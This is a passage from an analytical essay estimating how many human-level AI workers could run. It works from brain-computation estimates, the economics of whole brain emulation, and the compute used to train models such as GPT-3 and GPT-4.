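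Anthropic's growth gives some idea of how fast a company could expand. Its spending on computing rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, as customers rushed to use its models. But it probably still had less than a tenth of the world's running chips. A company that started with 15% of those chips would find it much harder to triple its share, because it would have to take chips from customers with contracts or wait for factories to make more. Human-level AI would bring in more money than today's models, so its developer would probably expand faster than Anthropic has, but reaching most of the world's chips would probably still take longer than a few months.

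The developer's own fleet of chips is therefore the best starting point for counting the first AI workers. The world total becomes more relevant later, or if several developers reach human level at about the same time. It could also matter immediately if someone stole the model and published it, since anyone with suitable chips could then run a copy.

The table below compares the three choices at the end of 2025, the latest date with reasonably good estimates. The training cluster is the size of one Meta built in late 2024, with 100,000 H100s. Newer sites are much larger. Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, and a company that trained a model on all of it would start with far more computing power to run it. By late 2026, the figures in the other two rows had probably grown to about 3 million and 40 million H100-equivalents.

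| Chips included | H100-equivalents | Useful FLOP/s at 10% utilisation | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training cluster | 100,000 | 10^19 | – |
| OpenAI's inference chips (half its fleet) | 870,000 | 8.7 × 10^19 | 9 |
| All AI chips running worldwide | 16 million | 1.6 × 10^21 | 18 |

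## How many AI workers follow from estimates of the brain's computing power?

The human brain is the only system known to be able to do everything a person does at work, so it is a natural guide to how much computing power an AI worker would need. Dividing the available computing power by the FLOP/s needed to match a brain gives an estimate of the number of AI workers. This method doesn't require knowing how the AI would work or how many tokens it would use, but plausible estimates of the FLOP/s needed differ by a factor of 10,000.

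*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who was then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

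Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computing power that would be enough to match the brain, which may be far more than the minimum. He compared this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that starts from the brain's mechanisms. A neuron sends signals by firing, which means that it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to its connections with other neurons. At each connection, called a synapse, the spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The estimate takes three steps:

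- The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so it has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- An average synapse receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
- Modelling the effect of one arriving spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, so the whole brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Using middle values, 3 × 10^14 synapses × 0.3 spikes a second × 10 FLOP per spike is about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is close to Carlsmith's best guess.

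The firing rate is lower than many earlier authors assumed. Some used 100 spikes a second, which alone would multiply the answer by at least 100. Carlsmith relied mainly on a 2003 study of the brain's energy use, which calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

The number of FLOP per spike depends more on judgement. One FLOP is enough if only the synapse's strength matters, because a computer can add that strength to the receiving neuron's running total. But a spike's effect also rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher allowed 40 FLOP for that. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 more than covers this. He allowed up to 100 more for learning, which changes the strength of synapses over time, though he considered learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate.

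A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second or more, whether or not it fires. Carlsmith's estimate for this part is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on how realistic the model of a neuron is. He thought the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that spread among groups of cells, would add little because most of them are slow or imprecise.

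The true figure could still lie outside this range. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, the requirement would rise to at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. In a 2020 study, researchers trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single brain cell. Running a network of that size for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave this result little weight, since a smaller network might have worked.

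Counting parts can also produce a figure that is much too high. Carlsmith showed this with Nvidia's V100, an AI chip with 20 billion transistors that switch about a billion times a second. Counting one FLOP each time a transistor switches would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual performance of about 10^14. Counting neurons may overstate the brain's computing power in the same way, because neurons are unreliable and the brain seems to use large groups of them to represent a single quantity, which a computer could represent with one number.

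### Estimates from function, physics and communication

A different approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scale up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre carries the results of ten edge or movement detections a second and that each detection takes a computer about 100 calculations, for a total of 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

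Neuroscientists have since found that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. Neural networks that predict the signals of individual retinal cells need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec estimated. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, although these networks too may be larger than necessary.

Carlsmith also tried scaling up from image recognition. A program that labelled photographs about as accurately as a person needed 10^10 FLOP/s to handle ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people can recognise them. To scale this up to the whole brain, he guessed how much of the visual cortex does this job and how much larger the program would need to be to match human vision fully. His guesses gave 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he doubted that it made sense to treat the program as doing a fraction of the visual cortex's work.

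Physics suggests an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Ordinary arithmetic on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits per operation, so a perfectly efficient computer with the same power supply could do about 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain doesn't do ordinary arithmetic, so it could in principle exceed this figure by getting more done with each bit it erases, but most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought that very unlikely. A single spike uses over 10 billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, so the brain seems to operate far below the limit.

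The last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. By one rough estimate, a V100 moves data at least ten times as fast as a brain. If the chip is also better at computing, the brain does less than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts instead applied the typical ratio of computing to communication in supercomputers to the brain and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate closely and gave them little weight.

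The case for 10^15 therefore depends mostly on counting spikes, with weak support from the other methods. Carlsmith warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low figures, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

### From the brain to the cost of running an AI

Open Philanthropy wanted the figure to help forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, was using brain estimates in her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, she treated computing power as a key bottleneck to progress.

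Cotra assumed that a model would probably be transformative if running it took about as much computation as a human brain uses. Cotra used this figure to estimate the computation needed for training, because training a model involves running it a huge number of times. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that takes 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took a billion times as much to train.

The estimated number of AI workers depends directly on how much computing power each one needs to run. In Cotra's framework, a lower estimate of the brain's computing power means that human-level AI takes less computing power to train, so it arrives sooner, and less to run, so the same chips support more copies. Karnofsky drew on her work for his estimate of several hundred million copies.

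### Dividing the chips by the brain

If matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, one H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would match one brain. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, in which case the same chip could match two.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's inference chips did about 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s of useful work in 2025, enough for about 116,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. The figures below apply the same division to other estimates of the brain's computing power, both for OpenAI's chips and for all the AI chips probably running in late 2026. The world figures assume 40 million H100-equivalents at 10% utilisation, all used for inference.

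| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | All AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of the spike count) | 11.6 million | 400 million |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 1.16 million | 40 million |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's best guess) | 116,000 | 4 million |
| 10^17 (high end of the spike count) | 1,160 | 40,000 |
| 10^21 (more than this is under 10% likely) | 0.1 | 4 |

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also prefers an estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s. The brains in the table run day and night, so at 10^15 FLOP/s OpenAI could have run the equivalent of about 500,000 full-time workers.

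Uncertainty about the brain matters much more than uncertainty about the chips. If matching a brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, OpenAI's chips in 2025 could have matched the working hours of only about 5,000 people, half the staff of the leading AI companies. If it takes 10^13, they could have matched the working hours of 51 million people, about 5,000 times that staff. Carlsmith considers both figures plausible, so someone using this method alone couldn't tell whether AI researchers would have added slightly to the number of human ones or vastly outnumbered them.

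The division also leaves out memory. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have as much memory and bandwidth as it needed, and warned readers not to infer from FLOP/s alone which machines could match a person. Ten V100s supply 10^15 FLOP/s, but if each synapse stores about one byte, it would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to hold all the synapses in a brain. The memory requirement would matter less for a large workforce, because many copies could share one stored set of synapses, as instances of a language model share its parameters. But if each copy learned on the job by changing its own synapses, every worker would need a separate set.

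### Why language models look so much cheaper

The main objection to this method is that today's AI systems do useful work with far less computation. GPT-5 has an estimated 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, so a worker producing 10 tokens a second would need 1 × 10^12 to 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, 170 to 1,000 times less than 10^15. Even the lowest brain estimate in the table is above this range. OpenAI's chips could have run 19 million to 116 million such workers in 2025, compared with 116,000 at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

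Most of the gap comes from the number of connections. With the middle values used earlier, the brain has 3 × 10^14 synapses, 1,000 to 6,000 times as many as GPT-5 has active parameters. Each synapse accounts for about 3 FLOP a second, compared with 20 for a parameter in a model producing 10 tokens a second, but this offsets only a small part of the difference.

Leaving out the parts of the brain that desk work may not need can't explain a several-hundredfold gap. Carlsmith doubted that it would reduce the computing requirement even tenfold. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons and is best known for controlling movement, and a few people born without one have reportedly had nearly normal intelligence. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use.

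Older AI systems showed a similar gap. Carlsmith cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who took two systems of near-human quality, one for speech recognition and one for translation, and compared the computation they used with the share of the brain he thought people use for those tasks. Scaled up to a whole brain, the speech system implied 10^12 FLOP/s and the translation system 10^13. The brain shares are guesses, but the results suggest that software can nearly match people at some language tasks with much less computation than a whole-brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would imply.

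Assuming a pace of 10 tokens a second may make language models look more efficient than they are, though, so it is fairer to compare the computation that a brain and a model use to finish the same job. In 2020, Carlsmith listed solving a complex software problem within an hour among the tasks a brain can do. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would use 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in that hour. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on hour-long software tasks, which is 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or 6 to 360 times less than the estimate for the brain.

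The gap could be smaller still, because Epoch AI treated those tokens as text the model wrote. If the model also read eight tokens for each one it wrote, as in Epoch's description of general usage, the totals would be nine times as high. The most demanding tasks would then take about 50% more computation than an hour of brain time, while the least demanding would still take one-fortieth as much. So for software tasks, the brain figure is probably too high, but it may not be hundreds of times too high.

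This doesn't contradict Carlsmith, who claimed only that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough. GPT-5 is evidence that it is more than enough for some tasks. It would be a mistake to treat his figure as the computing power an AI worker needs for every job.

The brain figure is more useful for jobs that AI can't do yet, because nobody can count the tokens a model needs for a task it always fails. An AI that could do those jobs might be much larger than today's models or think for much longer. A model running at 10 tokens a second would need 50 trillion active parameters, at least 170 times as many as GPT-5, to use 10^15 FLOP/s. To use the same computing power, a model of GPT-5's size would have to process 6 million to 36 million tokens for each hour of human work. Either could happen, particularly if developers reach human level by having a model try many approaches to each problem and keep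 the best.

For such jobs, 10^15 FLOP/s is a reasonable cautious guess, but the first human-level AI could need more. Carlsmith claims that good enough software could do the work with that much computing power, but he did not estimate how hard that software would be to create. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make brains efficient. The first developers to succeed might use a design that needs ten times as much computing power as a brain, in which case OpenAI's 2025 chips would have run about 12,000 copies.

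## How large a digital workforce did the economics of brain emulation predict?

Before language models could do office work, some researchers expected the first digital workers to be copies of particular people, made by whole brain emulation. Technicians would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a software model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer, where it should think and behave much as that person did. Anyone with a second computer could then run another copy with the same memories and skills. The best-known forecast based on this idea is for billions or even trillions of workers.

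*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which draws on a 2007 workshop at Oxford, describes what emulating a brain would require. Researchers would need a record of the brain's parts and connections, plus rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They could build an emulation from these without understanding how the brain produces intelligence.

The computing power needed depends on how small the simulated parts are. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail. Level 4 models each neuron's firing and updates 10^15 connections 1,000 times a second, at 10 FLOP per update. Level 5 divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments and updates the electrical state of each 10,000 times a second, at 1,000 FLOP per update. The last column below takes the useful computing power of all the AI chips probably running in late 2026, about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and divides it by their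 figure for each level.

| Level | Smallest things the model tracks | FLOP/s for one brain | Emulations the world's AI chips could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 4 million |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons | 10^18 | 4,000 |
| 5 | Electrical state of parts of neurons | 10^22 | 0.4 |
| 6 | Concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 0.0004 |
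| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 4 × 10^-22 |

The level 4 figure looks too low, because the roadmap's inputs multiply to 10^19, which would cut the number of emulations to 400. Memory would impose the same limit. A level 4 brain takes up 8,000 terabytes, the memory of 100,000 H100s, so 40 million H100s could hold only 400 different brains.

Most people at the workshop expected a successful emulation to need between level 4 and level 6, a range across which the possible population changes by a factor of 10 million. At level 4 the world's chips could run about 4,000 emulations, while at level 6 they would need about 40 minutes to produce one second of a single person's thought. (Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is lower because it covers doing a brain's tasks, which doesn't require copying a particular person.) Two participants thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, but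 that later ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5 once researchers knew which details to leave out. Moving from level 8 to level 5 would let the same computers run 100,000 times as many people.

### Copying until wages reach the cost of hardware

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has studied the economic consequences of brain emulation since the early 1990s. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an upload (an emulated person) who works as a contract lawyer. If someone offered to pay for a computer to run a copy of her, she might well agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. The copy would already know contract law, so it could earn a lawyer's wage almost immediately. It could even start life in debt for its own hardware and repay the debt from its earnings.

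If the wage is still well above what a copy needs to live on, the same reasoning justifies another copy, and then another. Each adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. Most uploads may refuse to copy themselves, but a few willing ones are enough to drive wages down, provided they don't agree to keep them high. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest income that any capable upload will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, but a large share of them are copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

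The lowest acceptable income could in principle be comfortable, but Hanson expected it to fall towards subsistence, because investors would prefer to lend to uploads who were content with very little, and those uploads would multiply fastest. Ordinary workers have avoided this so far because they take decades to raise and train. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), Hanson explains that wages rose because the economy grew faster than the supply of well-trained people. With emulation, that supply can grow as fast as factories can build computers.

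Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extends the argument to a whole society of "ems", his later name for emulations. He estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs. In an interview with Gizmodo he broke the wage into three parts:

- the cost of renting and running the hardware
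- the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of job

The cost of training is split among all the copies that do a job, so it matters much less in common jobs than in rare ones. Training that costs $1 million adds one cent per copy if there are 100 million copies, but $10,000 per copy if there are 100.

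### A worked example

Suppose 1 million human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and clients will spend $100 billion a year on contract lawyers regardless of the wage. An em that works as fast as a human lawyer costs $1,000 a year to run. Once copying brings the number of lawyers to 10 million, the wage falls to $10,000. That is still ten times the cost of running an em, so someone will pay to make another copy. Copying stops at 100 million lawyers, when the wage reaches $1,000. If wages settled at $4,000, the top of Hanson's range, there would be 25 million lawyers.

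The initial number of computers doesn't affect the outcome. If only 5 million suitable computers existed, 5 million lawyers could earn $20,000 each, but ems competing for those computers would bid the rent up to nearly $20,000. Supplying another computer would still cost only $1,000 a year, so manufacturers would keep building until there were 100 million.

The stock of computers does limit how many ems can run in the meantime. Hanson expects an em economy to double roughly every month, an estimate based partly on how quickly factories today can produce their own mass in machines. At that pace, the supply of computers would grow from 5 million to 100 million in a little over four months. At the recent growth rate of the world's AI chips, about 2.5-fold a year, the same increase would take more than three years.

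Demand affects the final number much more. The example holds clients' total spending fixed, so a hundredfold fall in the wage creates a hundred times as many jobs. The table shows what happens if demand responds more weakly or more strongly, and if hardware becomes ten times cheaper.

| Jobs created by a hundredfold fall in the wage | Lawyers when an em costs $1,000 a year | Lawyers when an em costs $100 a year |
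|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 10 million | 32 million |
| 100 times as many | 100 million | 1 billion |
| 1,000 times as many | 1 billion | 32 billion |

### Billions of ems at a thousand times human speed

The introduction to *The Age of Em* forecasts "many billions (and perhaps trillions)" of ems, most of them living in a few dense cities. A typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed. The forecast describes what an em economy would eventually build. Even if an em needs only 10^15 FLOP/s at human speed, 10 billion ems at 1,000 times that speed would need 10^28 FLOP/s, about 2.5 million times what the world's AI chips can usefully supply today. An economy that doubled its computing power every month would reach that level in 21 months. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two in human time.

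Hanson claims that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, between about a millionth of human speed and a million times human speed. In the example, a lawyer at 1,000 times human speed would cost $1 million a year and do 1,000 years of work in that time. Clients could hire 100 million lawyers at human speed or 100,000 of these faster ones for the same money. Operators of language models on present chips have much less room to trade numbers for speed. Hanson expects most ems to settle near 1,000 times human speed, partly because of signal delays. At that speed, two ems more than about 15 kilometres apart would notice a delay in conversation.

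Because an em's cost is proportional to its speed, very slow ems would also be very cheap. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of an em with $10 in savings when a year at human speed costs $100. At a thousandth of human speed, it needs 10 cents a year, which its savings can supply forever at 1% interest. A trillion retired ems at that speed would use no more computing power than a billion at human speed. Slowing down further eventually stops reducing the cost, because a slow em needs as much memory as a fast one. In AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson estimates that memory would become the main cost between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed.

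A headcount of ems is therefore a poor measure of how much work they do unless their speeds are also given. Hanson sometimes uses a speed-weighted population, in which one em at 1,000 times human speed counts as 1,000 people. In the book's chapter *Variations*, he expects this measure to grow even faster than the em economy, because falling hardware costs let each dollar of wages support more thinking.

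Ems would also need sleep, since their brains work like ours. Employers could avoid this downtime by copying a well-rested em at the start of each working day and ending or retiring the copy when its task was done. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs", estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, and expects most ems at any moment to be spurs.

### Would there be enough work?

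A critic in a mailing-list discussion from July 2000, *Re: Upload Economics*, objected that uploads would also spend money, which would create demand for labour and support wages. Hanson replied that including this effect gives the same result. The extra demand raises the number of ems but not their wage. In the lawyer example, if the ems' own spending doubles the market for contract law to $200 billion, the number of lawyers rises to 200 million, but the wage stays at $1,000 because anyone can still add a lawyer at that price.

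Wages might rise before they fall. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers start with the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes human labour more valuable, so wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, they can replace labour faster than they help it, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

The economy might also grow much more slowly than Hanson predicts, for instance if governments took years to approve new factories and power plants. That would make a population of trillions within two years very unlikely. Slower growth would have less effect on the predicted fall in wages, since ems could still compete for jobs. But if the bottleneck were in making computers, they would stay expensive to rent, and wages would stay well above the cost of making the hardware.

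### Would anyone limit the copying?

In a passage of the book reproduced by Econlib, Hanson explicitly assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing. They would have a reason to organise, because every upload who makes a copy lowers the wages of all the others, a point Hal Finney made to Hanson in the July 2000 discussion. If the lawyers agreed to keep their wage at $3,000, there would be 33 million of them instead of 100 million. Each would then be tempted to make extra copies that could earn three times their cost, so an agreement among many independent ems would probably break down.

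Governments could restrict copying ems by law. Hanson expects bans to fail without global cooperation and intrusive surveillance, because copying would move to other countries or continue in secret. But a ban would be easier to enforce if an em needed 10,000 H100s, which are difficult to hide, than if it ran on a cheap desktop machine. Restrictions could therefore work reasonably well at first but become less effective as computers improved.

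A single owner could limit the number of copies without a law. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make, so that it could charge enough to recover the cost of its training. A company that owned the only human-level AI model might likewise run fewer copies than its hardware allowed and charge more for each, at least until a competitor caught up.

### What if other AI comes first?

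In the 1994 essay, Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent machine is harder than copying a brain. In 2016 he still expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. Bayesian Investor, who reviewed the book in *The Age of Em* (2016), considered this one of its most uncertain assumptions. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex review, also had doubts. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's conclusions about what would follow from cheap ems but disagreed about how likely they were.

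Events so far favour the doubters, since language models already do paid work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 was detailed enough. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) found a significant chance of success before 2064 if emulation was possible at all. Other AI could well reach human level before either date.

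The argument about wages doesn't depend on whether brain emulations or AI systems come first. When Hanson (1998) announced his growth model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, he described it as covering "uploads or AIs". The argument might fit AI systems better, since a developer doesn't have to find a volunteer who is content with a subsistence wage.

### The number that could run and the number that would pay for itself

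The number of AI workers that could run is the available computing power divided by the computing power one worker needs. Hanson's argument is about how many would earn enough to cover the cost of their hardware, which can be more or fewer than the number that could run.

A level 4 emulation would need about 10,000 H100s at 10% utilisation, which would cost $20,000 an hour to rent at late-2026 prices. The world's chips have enough computing power for 4,000 of these emulations, but hardly any job would be worth the rent. In his blog post *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson says the em era will start when ems become cheaper than humans for most jobs. He adds that a crude emulation wouldn't be good enough, comparing it to a person on recreational drugs, who closely resembles their sober self but is worth much less to an employer.

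If a worker needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, it costs $20 an hour and the same chips could run 4 million workers. Employers would probably want far more than 4 million skilled professionals at that price, so the supply of chips would limit the workforce. Rents would rise above $20 an hour until manufacturers made enough chips to meet demand.

A worker that needs only 10 tokens per second from a model with 100 billion active parameters costs 4 cents an hour, and the chips could run 2 billion such workers, more than half the world's working population. Demand could easily be the limit again, because even at 4 cents an hour nobody would hire 2 billion workers who could do only a small part of most jobs.

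## How many copies could run on the computers that trained the model?

A company that has just trained a human-level model still has access to the chips it used for training. Training takes far more computation than running one copy, so those chips could run many copies at once. Several of the best-known estimates of the number of AI workers start from this observation.

### Three tokens for every training token

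For each token of training data, the model does a forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and then a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction and takes about 4. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, while running the finished model requires only the forward pass, at about 2. The computation used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens could run the finished model on about 30 trillion.

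Dividing those 30 trillion tokens by the length of the training run gives the number of tokens the same chips could process per second. Dividing again by the speed of one worker gives the number of workers:

**copies at once = (3 × training tokens) ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per worker)**

If training on 10 trillion tokens took 100 days, the chips processed about 1.2 million tokens a second. They could run the finished model at about 3.5 million tokens a second, enough for 350,000 workers at 10 tokens per second each.

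Neither the size of the model nor the number of chips appears in the formula. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many chips to train on the same data in the same time, but each copy also needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the number of copies stays the same.

Leaving out the training time gives round-the-clock worker-years instead of a number of copies. Training runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI found that this accounts for about a third of the progress in scaling up models since 2018. Extra days of training use more computation, but they don't let more copies run at once.

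### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens, using 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A forward pass takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so the same computation would be enough for about 9 × 10^11 forward passes, three for each training token. In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, converted this into years of human thought, assuming that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, 9 × 10^11 forward passes equal about 3,400 years of thought. If training took 35 days, the same chips could have done that much thinking in another 35 days by running about 35,000 copies at human speed.

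Tom Davidson made a similar estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so Davidson started from an estimated training cost of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and applied the Chinchilla rule. This rule, from a 2022 study by DeepMind, is that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of training compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. It implies about 500 billion parameters and 10^13 training tokens. The rest of the calculation is:

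- 3 × 10^13 training tokens = 30 trillion tokens the finished model could process
- 30 trillion tokens ÷ 115 days of training = 3 million tokens per second
- 3 million ÷ 10 tokens per second per worker = 300,000 copies

Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4's training compute would be enough for 130,000 years of work. This is roughly consistent with 300,000 copies running for 115 days, which would do about 95,000 years of work, or 114,000 if humans think at the slightly slower speed Steinhardt assumed.

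Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, which would allow 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. All of that growth comes from the data, because adding parameters raises the computing power needed to train the model and to run each copy by the same factor. If training took longer for each generation, the number of copies would grow more slowly.

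### Why Karnofsky's estimate is so much larger

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work. He based both numbers on Cotra's report but chose values that suited an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for running the AI is a tenth of her central estimate, and his figure for training it is about ten times her central estimate of the compute developers could afford by then. Karnofsky noted that her central assumptions would give even more copies.

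His answer is about 90,000 times the 3,400 years for GPT-3. The reason is that he assumed 3 million times as much training compute but a running cost only about 35 times as high. (GPT-3 needs roughly 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s to produce 500 tokens a minute.)

Karnofsky's assumptions are easier to judge when converted into tokens. A worker that uses 10^14 FLOP/s at 10 tokens per second is running a model with 5 trillion active parameters. Training a model of that size with 10^30 FLOP would take about 33,000 trillion tokens, or nearly 7,000 per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 10^30 FLOP would instead train a model of about 90 trillion parameters on 1,800 trillion tokens. Running that model would take 18 times as much computation, so there would be enough for about 17 million years of work. Steinhardt got a similar figure, 18 million, and thought Karnofsky's estimate was a bit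 high.

So Karnofsky's number depends on human-level AI needing little computing power to run but an extremely large amount to train. This could happen if an AI needed an enormous amount of practice to learn a job. But 10^30 FLOP is still about 2,000 times the computation used in the largest training run Epoch AI lists, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

On Karnofsky's assumptions, the company's computers could run about 300 million copies at once if training had taken a year, or more than a billion if it had taken 100 days.

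### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Steinhardt forecast in 2023 that the training compute for a leading model in 2030 would pay for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. He got there by scaling up GPT-3:

- He expected training runs of about 10^28 FLOP, 33,000 times GPT-3's.
- Under the Chinchilla rule, training data grows with the square root of training compute, so it would grow about 180-fold. That raises 3,400 years to about 620,000.
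- GPT-3 had about four times too many parameters for its training compute. Correcting for this gives 2.5 million years.
- He reduced the result to 1.8 million, partly because developers might run out of good text.

His middle 50% range was 400,000 to 10 million years. Much of the uncertainty comes from the supply of text. He calculated that training data would grow only eightfold by 2030 if developers could use only high-quality writing. But he thought this was too pessimistic, because they would probably find ways to use poorer text or have models write more.

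Steinhardt expected each copy to think five times as fast as a person, and said copies could think even faster if fewer of them ran. At five times human speed, the copies could finish 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. He also estimated that the company's chips could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed, assuming training took less than 1.2 years.

### How training has changed

GPT-4 probably took less computing power to run than Davidson assumed, because it is thought to be a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an example from the Korean company SK Telecom. In most of its layers, each token uses eight of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. As a result, the model uses only 33 billion of its 688 billion parameters for each token.

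Inactive parameters add almost no computation to either training or running, so the ratio of three tokens to one still holds. But leaving parameters inactive lets a developer train on more data with the same compute, which increases the number of copies. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute and active parameters imply about 20 trillion training tokens, twice Davidson's figure. If training took 95 days, as later estimates suggest, the chips could have run about 730,000 copies.

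Developers also now train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Davidson's 3 × 10^25 FLOP would train a 500-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, or a 100-billion-parameter model on 50 trillion. The smaller model would be somewhat less capable, but the same chips could run 1.5 million copies of it instead of 300,000. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold in this way by using more compute in training.

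SK Telecom chose the design of A.X K2 partly to make it faster to run, and trained it on about 250 tokens per active parameter. The Chinese company DeepSeek used even more. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its larger new model, Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 670 per active parameter. The smaller one, Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, nearly 2,500 per active parameter. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), with about a billion parameters, trained on about 4,700 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it is only a rough comparison for A.X K2 and the two DeepSeek models, but their ratios are too far above the rule for that to explain the difference.

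The other big change is reinforcement learning. After pretraining, the main stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful approaches more likely. The model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, so part of the training compute already goes to inference. Steinhardt gave an example in which a model writes 32 answers to each question and trains on five of them. Writing the answers takes 6.4 forward passes for every token used in training, and the backward pass takes as much compute as two more, for a total of 8.4 forward passes per training token instead of 3.

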